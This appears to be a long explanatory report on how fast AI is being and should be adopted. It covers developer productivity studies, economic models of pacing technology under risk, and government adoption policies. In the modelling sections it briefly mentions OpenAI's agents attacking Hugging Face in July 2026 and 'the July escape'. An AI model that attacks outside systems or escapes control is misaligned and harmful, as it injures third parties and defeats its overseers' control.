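The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the firm met its target. Little changed on the date of the order. Output rose by about 12% when a developer began to use AI, and kept rising with use. At April 2026 levels of use, the main estimate of the total gain is 46%. A less cautious estimate is that developers had roughly doubled their output after nine months with the tools.

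This looks like complementary investment, with programmers learning over months how to use a tool they could have bought on the first day. Adoption raised output by 44% in code collections the firm had created since 2022, but only by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. That resembles David's factories, where the gains were easiest to get in a new building. It also fits Patel's explanation, since models may be worse at understanding old code.

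The models were also improving in the same months. Anthropic released three new ones between September 2025 and February 2026, and the share of pull requests that the firm labelled as AI-written rose fastest after the release of Opus 4.5 in November. He and colleagues tried to separate the effect of new models from that of experience but could not. As a check, they pretended that a new model had come out in August 2025 and found an apparent effect as large as those of the real releases.

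If experience caused the gains, the developers would have kept improving with the model they had in the summer of 2025, and a pause in new models would have done the firm little harm. But a pause would have ended the gains if they came from better models. A large company could test which explanation is right by keeping a random half of its teams on an old model for six months while the other half got each new one, though it would have to accept that the teams on the old model might fall behind.

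The reviewers at this firm also came under pressure, because each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated review rose from 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also commented less often, and about half of all pull requests received an approval without any comments. Yet the firm didn't undo a larger share of its changes than before. Automated checking may therefore have relieved the bottleneck without doing much harm, although the study couldn't measure harm that builds up slowly, such as code that nobody at the firm understands.

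The firm switched its main coding tool from Cursor to Claude Code within a year, and its output kept rising. Its integration work evidently carried over well, so waiting is a poor explanation for slow adoption in software. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the firm's spending on Claude Code rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold.

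The result is uncertain partly because the developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Averaged over all the months after adoption, the simplest method gives a gain of 42%, but two methods that compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted give 14% and 18%, and neither estimate is statistically significant. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. They also counted pull requests rather than measuring the value of the new code.

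In its early-2025 trial, METR decided at random whether 16 experienced programmers could use AI for each of 246 tasks on projects they knew well, which kept their own choices about when to use AI from skewing the comparison. The programmers took 19% longer with AI. They had predicted that it would make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster, which is a good reason to distrust surveys in which workers estimate their own savings.

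The trial's results are dated, since the tools it tested are well over a year old. METR began a follow-up in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Programmers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, but the margin of error in both groups was wide enough to include no effect. METR warned that the figures probably understated the benefit. Some programmers had refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and others had held back the tasks they most wanted to use it for.

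The change from a slowdown to a probable speed-up supports the missing-capability explanation better than the organisational one, because the original programmers were still working on the same sort of projects. But they had also had several more months to practise, so METR's comparison has the same weakness as the study of the 802 developers.

Skill also seems to matter. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise AI-written code and ran it on more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that AI had raised productivity by 3.6% by the end of 2024. The whole gain came from experienced programmers, although beginners used AI for more of their code (37% against 27%). Programming experience is a complement to AI that a firm can't buy quickly.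 At the firm with 802 developers, however, junior and senior engineers gained similar amounts. This may be because newer tools need less skill, or because a company that encourages everyone to use AI trains its beginners better than the internet does.

### Whether firms set the pace

In November 2026, economists told Kevin Warsh, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, that firms, not the technology, determine how fast AI spreads. Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026) also reports that they called current use "wide but shallow". The agenda of the San Francisco Fed's *Productivity and Jobs Task Force Conference* (2026) lists Warsh as chairing a discussion with the economists Nick Bloom, Jonathan Levin and Cecilia Rouse and the computer scientist Dan Huttenlocher the day before the article appeared.

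This was expert opinion, not the result of a new study. CNA's *Fed's Warsh says emerging technologies to have 'significant impact'* describes much of the day's conversation as speculative. Still, Bloom had relevant evidence, as one of the researchers behind the survey in which nine in ten executives saw no effect of AI on productivity. Neil Ashe, who runs the lighting company Acuity, made a similar point at a Stanford event described in SIEPR's *Cutting through AI noise*. He said that changing the company was the hard part, not the technology itself.

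The claim most directly supports complementary investment, but it doesn't rule out model quality as a reason for slow adoption. A firm also sets its own pace when it waits for a better model, or tries one and rejects it for making mistakes. The economists deny only that better models would automatically spread faster. The rise from 40% to 180% in programmers' commits shows that better models can greatly increase use in at least one occupation, although firms then decide how much of the extra code reaches customers.

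The economists also warned that white-collar workers might suffer something like the "China shock", the loss of American factory jobs after imports from China surged in the 2000s. Slow adoption today would not prevent that, because firms that spend years preparing to use AI could all start relying on it at about the same time. A slower frontier wouldn't necessarily spread out the job losses either, if firms were already preparing to use existing models.

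New companies may not need those years of preparation. Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, told the conference that twice as many new businesses were launching on its platform each week as a year earlier. Max Levchin of the lender Affirm said that AI had made his engineers five times as productive, a much larger gain than He and colleagues found at a firm that was unusually keen on AI. Neither figure isolates the effect of AI, but a start-up has no old approval process to change and can use a better model as soon as it appears. If much of the gain from AI comes from new firms, as much of the gain from electricity came from new factories, then a slower frontier would hold back some of the fastest adopters and do little to help the wholesaler still negotiating with its auditor.

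## Economic models of the best pace

A firm deciding when to adopt AI counts its own costs and profits. It has little reason to count the losses of a clerk who can't find another job, or of strangers if the technology turns out to be dangerous. Economists have modeled how fast a society should develop and adopt AI when those losses count too. Many of the numbers are guesses, but the models show which assumptions justify slowing down, and whether to slow AI's development or its use.

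### Learning by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a hidden danger. If it does, a disaster will reveal the danger at an unpredictable date, and from then on every sector that uses the technology suffers damage. Some of these sectors can't switch back. Secondary schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of language models even after it became clear that students were learning less.

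In the model, each year without a disaster makes a hidden danger seem less likely, and society learns this equally fast whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Gradual adoption is therefore best, starting in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. Faster improvement in the technology can justify slower adoption if the damage is large and grows with the technology's abilities.

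A two-period illustration, much simpler than their model, shows why. Using the technology now yields a benefit *b*, which grows to *b*(1 + *g*) in the next period. With probability *p* the technology proves harmful and those who have adopted it cannot withdraw it, which costs *d* times the next period's benefit. Waiting for one period reveals the danger at no cost except the benefit forgone. If the technology is safe, society will use it in the second period either way. So adopting now gains *b* and risks an expected loss of *pdb*(1 + *g*), and society should do it only if

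*pd*(1 + *g*) < 1.

If *b* is 100, *p* is 0.1 and *d* is 8, the left side is 0.8 without growth and 1.2 with 50% growth.

| | Adopt now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | 100 + 90 − 80 = 110 | 90 |
| Growth of 50% | 100 + 135 − 120 = 115 | 135 |

Growth makes the technology more valuable and also more harmful if it goes wrong. Someone who waits gets most of the extra value and avoids the extra harm. But if the harm stayed at 800 no matter how good the technology became, the expected loss would be 80 in both rows, and society should adopt immediately.

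In this example, society adopts later with fast progress but is better off (135) than without it (110). The example is a reason to slow adoption, but not development.

The full model has a similar rule. A sector should use the new technology when

*αQ*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > *μλη* [*Q*ₒ / (*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*δ* − *α*)*Q*ₙ / (*ρ* − *g*ₙ)].

The left side is the extra output today, where *Q*ₙ and *Q*ₒ are the qualities of the new and old technologies and *α* is how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, *μ* is the current probability that a danger exists, *λ* is the yearly rate at which a real danger would become apparent, and *η* is the chance that the sector couldn't switch back. The bracket is the total loss to a trapped sector from then on, which depends on the damage *δ*, the discount rate *ρ* and the growth rates *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ. If *g*ₙ is close to *ρ*, the possible loss is very large, while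 a short delay hardly reduces the benefits because most of them lie far in the future.

Acemoglu and Lensman try the model with a 20% chance of a hidden danger, which would take 20 years on average to appear and do damage worth one to five times a sector's output. Half of the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it. The old technology improves by 2% a year, and the new one by either 2.6% or 3.8%. Putting these values into the rule gives the following shares of sectors that should have adopted, as long as no disaster has happened:

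| Years without a disaster | Probability of a hidden danger | Adoption if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year | Adoption if it improves by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

At year 20, more sectors should be using the faster technology, because it is already much better than the old one. Later, its greater capacity for harm matters more.

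The figures in this table are too tentative a basis for planning a 60-year rollout. To get the 20%, Acemoglu and Lensman took the median estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI experts and doubled it to cover lesser misuse. They call the paper a first attempt. They also show that the result reverses if the damage is smaller than the technology's output, because a sector that is stuck with the technology then still gains as it improves. The abstract of their 2023 working paper omits the condition that the damage be large, so people who know only that version may think the result is more general than it is. The wholesaler's invoice tool, whose mistakes cost less than it saves, probably belongs in the small-damage case.

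In this model, firms left to themselves adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt in the wrong order. Disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms, so the platforms might be among the first to adopt when they should be among the last. The government could correct both problems by taxing use of the technology, at a rate for each sector that reflects the damage its firms ignore. A single rate for all sectors would delay adoption but couldn't change the order.

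Setting many different tax rates requires a lot of information. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a simpler policy, a "regulatory sandbox", in which less dangerous sectors may use the technology freely and the most dangerous ones may not use it until a set date. The regulator would still have to know roughly which sectors are dangerous. If it could prevent the harmful uses directly, however, faster adoption might be best.

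### Learning by use

The most questionable assumption is that society learns about the danger just as quickly even if nobody uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend it by saying people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. That is plausible for hacking, which researchers can test in a laboratory, but less so for the effect of chatbots on how much children learn.

Suppose instead that people can discover the danger only by using the technology. The other numbers in the two-period illustration stay the same, with growth of 50%. Society can now also try the technology in a tenth of the economy, and we assume for now that a trial of this size always reveals the danger if it is real.

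| | If time reveals the danger | If only use reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt everywhere now | 115 | 115 |
| Try it in a tenth of the economy | 133 | 133 |
| Wait | 135 | 15 |

Limited early adoption earns 10 now, carries an expected loss of 12, and still lets society get the 135 later, so it is worth 10 + 135 − 12 = 133. Waiting is slightly better if society learns something from it. If society learns nothing, limited early adoption is by far the best choice, because waiting only postpones the whole gamble to the second period, where it is worth 135 − 120 = 15.

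However, the trial might miss a real danger. If society would then adopt AI everywhere, the trial is better than immediate full adoption only if it would detect the danger more than five times in six. A trial of a tool that reads X-rays might be that reliable. A trial would be less likely to detect a risk of mass unemployment, because clerks who lose their jobs in a small trial can find work in the rest of the economy.

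*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning. In its model, a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology in each period and can't scale it back down. Both greater scale and the passage of time produce information. The firm cares less about harm or gains more from success than society does, and it may know things the regulator doesn't.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an "adaptive speed limit". The regulator works out how fast it would go if it ran the technology itself, using only its own information, and makes that pace the firm's ceiling. The ceiling changes as the regulator learns more. They prove that no other policy gives society a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm may be learning. Among policies with this guarantee, it is also the only one that the regulator would never later have reason to replace.

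The regulator doesn't need to worry about a firm that stays below the ceiling. The firm is more willing to take risks than society, so if even the firm wants to hold back, society should want the same. But this reasoning doesn't apply to firms that hold back because rivals would copy their work, which is one of the reasons CSIS gives for subsidising adoption. Such a firm gains less from success than society does, which violates the model's assumption that the firm gains at least as much.

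An adaptive limit could stop rising after a bad accident or rise quickly after reassuring tests, whereas Nardo's cap on training runs would rise by the same percentage each year whatever anyone discovered. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call for a pause looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not done significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A regulator with an adaptive limit might have allowed the models of 2023 and tightened the limit in July 2026.

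Their proof doesn't show where the regulator should set the ceiling, and they don't say who should decide or how to enforce it. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), considers only learning by use. In that setting, a simple policy that combines a fixed tax on risky research with a hard quota on experiments has a similar guarantee.

### Workers who can't borrow

Firms may automate too quickly, and harm the workers they displace, even when everyone knows exactly what automation will do. In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2024) explain that this can happen because displaced workers take a long time to find new jobs and can't borrow much in the meantime.

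Suppose automation costs a clerk £10,000 of income this year, and she expects to earn more once she has retrained. She could keep paying her rent by borrowing against those future earnings, but no bank will lend to her, so she would give up £12,000 later to have £10,000 now. The firm's shareholders, who can borrow and save freely, would accept £11,000 later in return for £10,000 now. Both sides would gain if the shareholders lent her the £10,000 and she repaid between £11,000 and £12,000, but nobody can arrange the loan. Slower automation is a rough substitute, because it gives the clerk more income in the years when she needs it most.

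The firm ignores this benefit, so a tax on automation can make the economy more efficient even if the government doesn't care about inequality. If the government could give displaced workers enough money to get through the transition, it would not need to slow automation for this reason. Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi doubt that it can, because the taxes needed to fund those transfers would also do harm.

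They estimate the best policy with a more detailed model that matches American wages by occupation since 1980. Automation would get halfway to its final level in 16 years without a tax and in 22 years with the best tax. The tax begins at about 5% of investment in automation, rises to 7% over a decade, and falls to almost nothing by year 25. After that, the workers have moved on and a tax would only discourage useful investment.

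| Group | Change in welfare, as a share of consumption | For someone who spends $40,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Workers in automated occupations | +0.80% | +$320 |
| Other workers | −0.19% | −$76 |
| New generations | −0.08% | −$32 |
| Society as a whole | +0.20% | +$80 |

These are modest gains for six years of delay, and some people lose. The gain is also sensitive to how the model is built. Beraja and Zorzi estimated it at 4% in their 2022 draft, 20 times as much. The data are mostly about machines and computers replacing routine work, so AI could have quite different effects, particularly if it automates the jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move into.

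Beraja and Zorzi also compare the tax with compensation. To help workers in automated occupations as much as the tax does, the government would have to pay each of them about $20,000 on average in wage supplements. With 5 million such workers, that comes to $100 billion, orders of magnitude more than the United States now budgets for Trade Adjustment Assistance, its programme for workers who lose their jobs to imports. Slowing automation is the better choice if a government won't spend that much or can't identify the right workers quickly enough. Otherwise, paying them directly avoids delaying useful technology.

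*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) argues for a similar policy on grounds of inequality. In its model, young people can choose which skills to learn, but today's routine workers can no longer switch to other kinds of work. Under the current American tax system, cheaper automation could therefore greatly increase inequality. The best policy in the model is to tax robots until those workers retire and then remove the tax.

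Guerreiro and colleagues' case for a robot tax also depends on which other policies the government can use. In their 2018 draft, they find that combining the tax with higher income taxes would reduce inequality but make the economy substantially less efficient. An ideal income tax would reduce efficiency less but be difficult to put into practice. If the government instead gave everyone the same cash rebate, it should tax robots only while automation was still partial. Even fairly simple compensation can therefore reduce the need to slow automation.

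Both economic models support a temporary tax on using automation, but they give little support to a cap on training new AI models. Under a cap, firms could keep replacing clerks with the AI they already had, and the cap would also delay medical uses that displaced nobody. A tax on companies' use of AI, which Rajan mentions, is much closer to what these economists recommend.

### Growth against extinction

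Extinction is different because nobody would be left to compensate or to learn from the disaster. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much of this risk a society should accept in return for faster growth.

In his first model, running an advanced AI raises consumption by *g* a year and has a probability *r* each year of killing everyone. If *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, society should run the AI as long as

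*v* < *g* / *r*.

In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so *v* is roughly 6. If AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year at an annual risk of 1%, *g* / *r* is 10, which is above *v*, and society should go ahead. At a risk of 2%, the ratio falls to 5, which is below *v*, and society should switch the AI off immediately. Jones says he made up both risks, and nobody can measure the real one accurately enough to tell whether it is closer to 1% or 2%.

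Even at a risk of 1%, society should stop eventually. As people get richer, they value another year of life more relative to extra consumption, until *v* reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure this with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is 1, 2 and 3 in the rows below.

| Benefit of doubling consumption a second time, compared with the first | How long to run the AI | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction |
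|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 40 years | 55 times as high | 33% |
| Half as much | 4.5 years | 1.57 times as high | 4% |
| A quarter as much | 2.4 years | 1.27 times as high | 2% |

People who agree on all the facts could therefore still disagree about whether to run the AI for two years or forty. Poorer people might reasonably accept more risk than richer ones, because they have more to gain from higher consumption.

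In Jones's second model, society chooses once between using the AI, which might immediately kill everyone, and never using it. The table shows the highest extinction risk that society should accept in return for different benefits.

| Benefit of a second doubling | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost the same | 35% | 93% | 57% |
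| Half as much | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| A quarter as much | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, infinite consumption justifies little more risk than fast growth does, because consumption can make people only so much better off. Longer life is much more valuable. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and the benefit of extra years doesn't shrink the way the benefit of extra consumption does. Much of the case for taking the gamble therefore depends on whether AI will cure diseases, as Amodei expects.

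Caring more about future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction. If people in the middle row care much more about the distant future, the highest acceptable risk in return for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy more that they value. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from about 30% to 91%, because so many future people would live longer. Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse should accept less risk than the levels in his tables.

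Neither model includes the option of waiting while researchers make the AI safer, although Jones says that waiting might be best. His numbers can be used to estimate roughly how much a delay would have to reduce the risk. This example uses the middle row and assumes that using the AI now carries a 4% risk of extinction. If AI's only benefit is to make consumption grow by 10% a year, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk to less than about 3.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, the delay has to reduce the risk to about 3.4%, because more people die during the wait.

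Tom Houlden extended Jones's model to study pauses in more detail. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code. In the corrected version, some pauses are worthwhile. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), Jones lists his follow-up paper on how much society should spend to reduce the risk. Such spending might be a better way to reduce it than giving up years of growth.

### Separating development from adoption

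The word "pace" means something different in nearly every one of these models.

| Model | What society speeds up or slows down | Reason to go slower | Policy it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Adoption, sector by sector | Time reveals hidden dangers | Taxes on use, or a temporary ban in dangerous sectors |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | The scale of a technology, in development or deployment | Use and time both reveal dangers | A ceiling that changes with the evidence |
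| Beraja and Zorzi | Firms' investment in automation | Displaced workers can't borrow | A temporary tax on automation |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | Firms' use of robots | Current workers can't change occupation | A robot tax until they retire |
| Jones | The use of an AI that speeds up growth | Extinction | Stopping if the risk is too high |

Jones's model comes closest to the argument for pacing frontier AI development, but it doesn't separate building AI from using it. Acemoglu and Lensman take the speed of development as given and ask only how fast adoption should be. Their result that faster progress can justify slower adoption is therefore not evidence that developers should slow down.

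The difference matters if developing the technology is enough to cause the harm, as in the July escape. In the two-period illustration with growth of 50%, now suppose that a dangerous technology causes the same damage whether or not anyone has adopted it. The expected loss is 120 in either case, so waiting to adopt gives up 100 without reducing that loss. To reduce it, society has to change what developers build.

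Suppose it can hold growth to zero while people use the existing technology.

| | Fast development | No further development |
|---|---|---|
| Damage of 8 times the benefit | 100 + 135 − 120 = 115 | 100 + 90 − 80 = 110 |
| Damage of 10 times the benefit | 100 + 135 − 150 = 85 | 100 + 90 − 100 = 90 |

With these numbers, stopping development is worthwhile only if the damage is more than 9 times the benefit. But that threshold is calculated assuming researchers do nothing useful during the stop. If they could cut the probability of harm from 10% to 5%, stopping would be worth 155 even in the first row of the table (100 + 95 − 40), compared with 115 for going fast.

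Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for this kind of progress in an extension of their model, in which a dangerous technology can become safe over time as people develop remedies. Remedies arrive no faster, and perhaps more slowly, when the technology is at a larger scale. An adaptive speed limit is still the best policy, but waiting has a second benefit because it gives people time to develop remedies. The extension doesn't separate development from deployment either, so a regulator can't use it to decide whether to limit training runs or the number of hospitals that use a model.

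Two economics papers from October 2026 study frontier development more directly. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* considers how to pace AI when nobody knows how productive safety research will be, and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* considers how to divide developers' computing power. Both cite Amodei's call for pacing and the AI Futures Project's proposals for regulation. A government considering a slowdown would most need to know how productive safety research is, which can't be determined by economic modeling alone. Researchers would have to measure how much safer a given amount of time and computing power makes a frontier AI model.

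## Policies to speed adoption and their record

Governments that want AI to spread faster can pay firms to buy it, teach people to use it, provide data and computing power, change the law, or buy AI themselves. Each policy removes a different obstacle, so a firm held back by something else may not respond.

### Matching the instrument to the obstacle

Suppose the wholesaler's invoice software costs £4,000 a year, and connecting it to the accounting system and redesigning the approvals takes £20,000 of staff time. A government voucher for half the price of the software would save the firm £2,000, or about 8% of its first-year costs. The auditor would still insist on a manager's signature, even if the software were free.

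| What holds the adopter back | What the government can offer | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Subsidies or tax relief | Most of the cost is staff time, or the firm would have paid anyway |
| Lack of know-how | Advice and training | Staff learn to use a tool that their employer won't let them use |
| Lack of data or computing power | Shared datasets, public data centres | The firm's own records are a mess, or it already rents all the computing power it needs |
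| Legal doubt | Clearer liability, supervised trials | The law is already clear and the tool is too risky |
| Weak demand for new products | Public procurement | Public bodies have the same old systems and skill shortages as firms |

Subsidies also go to people who didn't need them. If a government pays *s* to each adopter, *A* firms adopt with the subsidy, and *A*₀ would have adopted without it, then each additional adopter costs

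*sA* / (*A* − *A*₀).

If 100 firms claim £2,000 each and 80 of them would have bought the software anyway, the government pays £10,000 for each of the 20 extra adopters. Tax relief also subsidises firms that would have bought anyway. It gives firms more freedom to choose what they buy, but a firm without taxable profits may get nothing from it.

Changing liability law can increase adoption while doing harm. If a new law excused hospitals from paying for a model's errors, a hospital would adopt a model that saved it £4 on each letter but caused errors with an expected cost of £5 per letter, and its patients would bear the harm. Clarifying the law without weakening it could reduce adoption if some hospitals had wrongly assumed that the vendor would pay for errors.

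### China and the United States

China has the most ambitious targets. In August 2025, its State Council called for "new generation smart terminal devices" and AI agents to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030 (*Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation*, 2025). CSIS describes this as a 90% national adoption target, but the devices include AI-powered phones, computers, connected cars and wearables. Consumers could bring China much closer to the target by replacing their phones, even if no business changed how it operates.

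The plan, known as "AI Plus", covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It uses almost every instrument in the table, including public procurement, shared datasets, cheaper computing power, skills training and national bases for testing new applications. The State Council also wants rules that tolerate failed experiments, which could help managers who fear blame more than wasting money. It tells officials to assess which jobs AI puts at risk and to steer innovation towards areas that create employment. The plan has no overall budget and leaves the details to ministries and provinces.

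Ministries have since written plans for particular sectors. The manufacturing plan, translated in CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, calls for 1,000 "benchmark enterprises". According to CSET, officials also want three to five general-purpose models in deep use across manufacturing. The Ministry of Education issued its *“AI + Education” Action Plan* in April 2026. The benchmark enterprises would be a good investment if other factories could copy them, but Goel and Pearl point out that industrial AI often has to be fitted to each site, so many of the lessons probably won't transfer.

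The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has no comparable target and no budget of its own. It recommends "regulatory sandboxes", in which firms can test AI products under a regulator's supervision, and asks federal agencies to develop standards for sectors such as health care and farming. It would also let employers pay for AI training tax-free and give federal employees access to language models where their work could benefit. CSIS praises the sandboxes and standards, along with regulatory relief and the promotion of American AI exports. Most of these measures address legal uncertainty. Promoting exports may strengthen American AI companies, but it doesn't help an American wholesaler that has nobody to connect its software.

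Goel and Pearl therefore propose "AI Adoption Accelerators" at colleges and universities. Staff would ask nearby firms what they need and design short, practical courses to meet those needs. Students would then install AI at those firms through coursework, internships or jobs. Firms could get help paying interns, and those that hired graduates could get discounts on software and equipment. The accelerators would also take people without degrees. The proposal is well suited to firms' lack of know-how, and it would give work to young people who are struggling to find it.

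The proposed funding may give the colleges closest to small local firms the least reason to take part. The government would pay participating colleges more for the overheads of federally funded research. If the overhead rate rose by one percentage point, a university with $500 million in direct research funding would gain $5 million, while a community college with $200,000 would gain $2,000.

### Europe and Britain

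When the European Commission published its *Apply AI Strategy* (2025) in October, it reported that only 13.5% of EU businesses used AI. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, later put the 2025 figure at 20%, but the strategy came out too late in the year to have contributed much to the increase. The Commission is putting about €1 billion from existing programmes into the strategy, across sectors including health care, robotics, defence, farming and film.

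The European Commission's plans for hospitals address the know-how and reliability obstacles together. New screening centres would test AI tools on local patients, and a network of experts would write guidance on using and monitoring them. Public offices would get a shared collection of open-source tools. For small firms, the EU has turned its more than 250 local innovation hubs into "Experience Centres for AI". The Commission says that small firms need impartial advice, but it also wants the hubs to promote European AI. These aims conflict when an American product would suit a firm best.

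Britain announced its main programme in June 2026. In *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit* (2026), the technology secretary repeated the government's goal of making Britain the fastest adopter in the G7 and promised more than £200 million. Half of that goes to BridgeAI, which matches British companies with British AI suppliers and gives them practical help. Other money would support businesses in the government's AI Growth Zones and a "Tech Town" programme that began in Barnsley. A further £11 million fund supports AI assurance, which means independent checks on whether AI systems work as their sellers claim.

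The government also wants to train 10 million people, almost a third of the workforce, in AI skills by 2030. By April 2026 it had delivered 1.7 million courses, which would amount to 850,000 people if the average participant took two. The figure also doesn't measure whether employers let participants use what they learned.

According to techUK's *Chancellor’s AI Adoption Summit and Government’s AI Adoption Package* (2026), experts appointed for each priority sector repeatedly named the same obstacles: lack of skills, weak leadership, uncertainty about the rules, poor access to data, and difficulty moving beyond pilots. BridgeAI and the training address several of these. A £750 million public supercomputer, due in 2030, may help British researchers and AI companies, but it does little for firms that subscribe to AI models. To reduce uncertainty about the rules, the government is setting up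 an AI Growth Lab, beginning with legal services.

On 31 August the government opened the first competitions under a £100 million scheme to buy AI for public services. Small suppliers can get some of the money in advance and keep the intellectual property they create (HM Treasury, *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, 2026). This could help a start-up that has a good product but no customers. But a hospital that chooses a supplier partly to develop the British AI industry may not get the best tool for its patients.

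The CBI, Britain's largest business lobby, wants the government to do more to speed adoption. It would make the government an "anchor customer" for British AI and give firms a map of the regulations that apply to them. Under a "no wrong door" rule, any regulator a firm approached would direct it to the right one. The CBI also proposes a voluntary code for responsible adoption and a temporary group of officials and businesses to oversee delivery. It thinks the firms pulling ahead are those that redesign their work, and that access to technology matters less. In *The Adoption Decade* (2026), the CBI and Oliver Wyman ask the government to judge its efforts by the difference they make to people's lives, not by the number of pilots. Few programmes are judged this way yet. The Scottish Government's *Supporting businesses to harness AI* reports that a £1 million programme helped more than 1,000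 businesses in its first year, at less than £1,000 each, but doesn't give the effect on the businesses' output.

### A voucher that few firms wanted

Britain has tried to speed up the adoption of ordinary business software with discounts. Help to Grow: Digital opened in January 2022 with a budget of £296 million and a target of 100,000 small and medium-sized firms. Firms could get half off the price of approved software for up to a year, with the discount capped at £5,000. The scheme was due to run until March 2025 but closed to applications in February 2023 because too few firms had used it to justify the cost, according to the UK government's *Final opportunity for businesses to access Help to Grow*.

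RSM UK Consulting's *Evaluation of Help to Grow* (2023) gives the numbers:

| Stage | Firms |
|---|---|
| Target over the life of the scheme | 100,000 |
| Applications | 1,507 |
| Vouchers issued | 1,377 |
| Vouchers redeemed | 830 |

Even if every firm that redeemed a voucher had received the full £5,000, the government would have paid out only £4.15 million in discounts, or 1.4% of the budget.

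Many owners had never heard of the scheme. Others couldn't find the software they needed, because the vouchers covered only accounting, customer-management and, later, online-shop software from a short list of approved vendors. Officials had kept the list narrow partly because they feared fraud after the abuse of pandemic support schemes. The application process wasn't to blame, since 84% of the firms surveyed were satisfied with how long it took.

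The discount also reached the wrong firms. The government wanted to help owners who didn't know what software was available or how they might use it. Many applicants already knew what they wanted, and the vouchers mainly helped them settle on a product sooner. One-to-one advice might have reached the owners who didn't, but the government closed the scheme before offering any. The website had articles and a diagnostic tool, which only about a third of the surveyed firms used.

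Three quarters of the firms in a follow-up survey said they would not have bought the software without the voucher. If the same share held among all firms that redeemed one, the scheme produced about 620 additional adopters. But only 106 firms answered, a response rate of 9%, and recipients of a subsidy may exaggerate how much they needed it. RSM had planned to compare participants with similar firms but dropped the comparison when the scheme closed early.

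The survey also shows that adoption does not necessarily raise output. Of the firms that answered, 60% reported saving time and 35% reported higher sales, but only 10% reported lower unit costs. Some hadn't finished moving their data or training their staff. A few worried about paying the full price once the voucher ran out.

In December 2026 the government tried discounts again. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Up to 95% discounts offered through partnership to help small businesses* (2026) announced a partnership with 17 technology and finance firms, which provide the discounts themselves. Xero offers 95% off its accounting software for six months, and Intuit offers 75% off QuickBooks for a year. If a package normally costs £40 a month, a 95% discount for six months saves £228, far less than the cost of the staff time that a serious reorganisation takes.

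This scheme improves on its predecessor in some ways. Taxpayers don't pay for discounts on software that firms would have bought anyway, and many of the offers include coaching or help setting up the software. Small businesses had told the department that they didn't know where to look and lacked skills and confidence, so the coaching may help them more than the discounts. But the coaching mostly comes from companies selling products, which are unlikely to advise a wholesaler with 40 invoices a month to keep typing them in by hand.

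### Paying hospitals to keep electronic records

Larger subsidies can work. The HITECH Act, which Congress passed in 2009, paid American hospitals and doctors to use electronic health records, and eventually paid out more than $35 billion. Recipients had to show "meaningful use" of their systems, for example by prescribing drugs electronically, and from 2015 the government cut its payments to many of those that still hadn't complied. The share of hospitals with at least a basic system rose from under 10% in 2008 to 84% in 2015.

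Some of that increase would have happened anyway. Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared hospitals that could claim the money with others, such as psychiatric hospitals, that couldn't. In *HITECH Act Drove Large Gains in Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (2017), they report these average annual increases in the share of hospitals with electronic records:

| | Before the payments | After the payments began |
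|---|---|---|
| Eligible hospitals | 3.2 percentage points | 14.2 percentage points |
| Ineligible hospitals | 0.1 percentage points | 3.3 percentage points |

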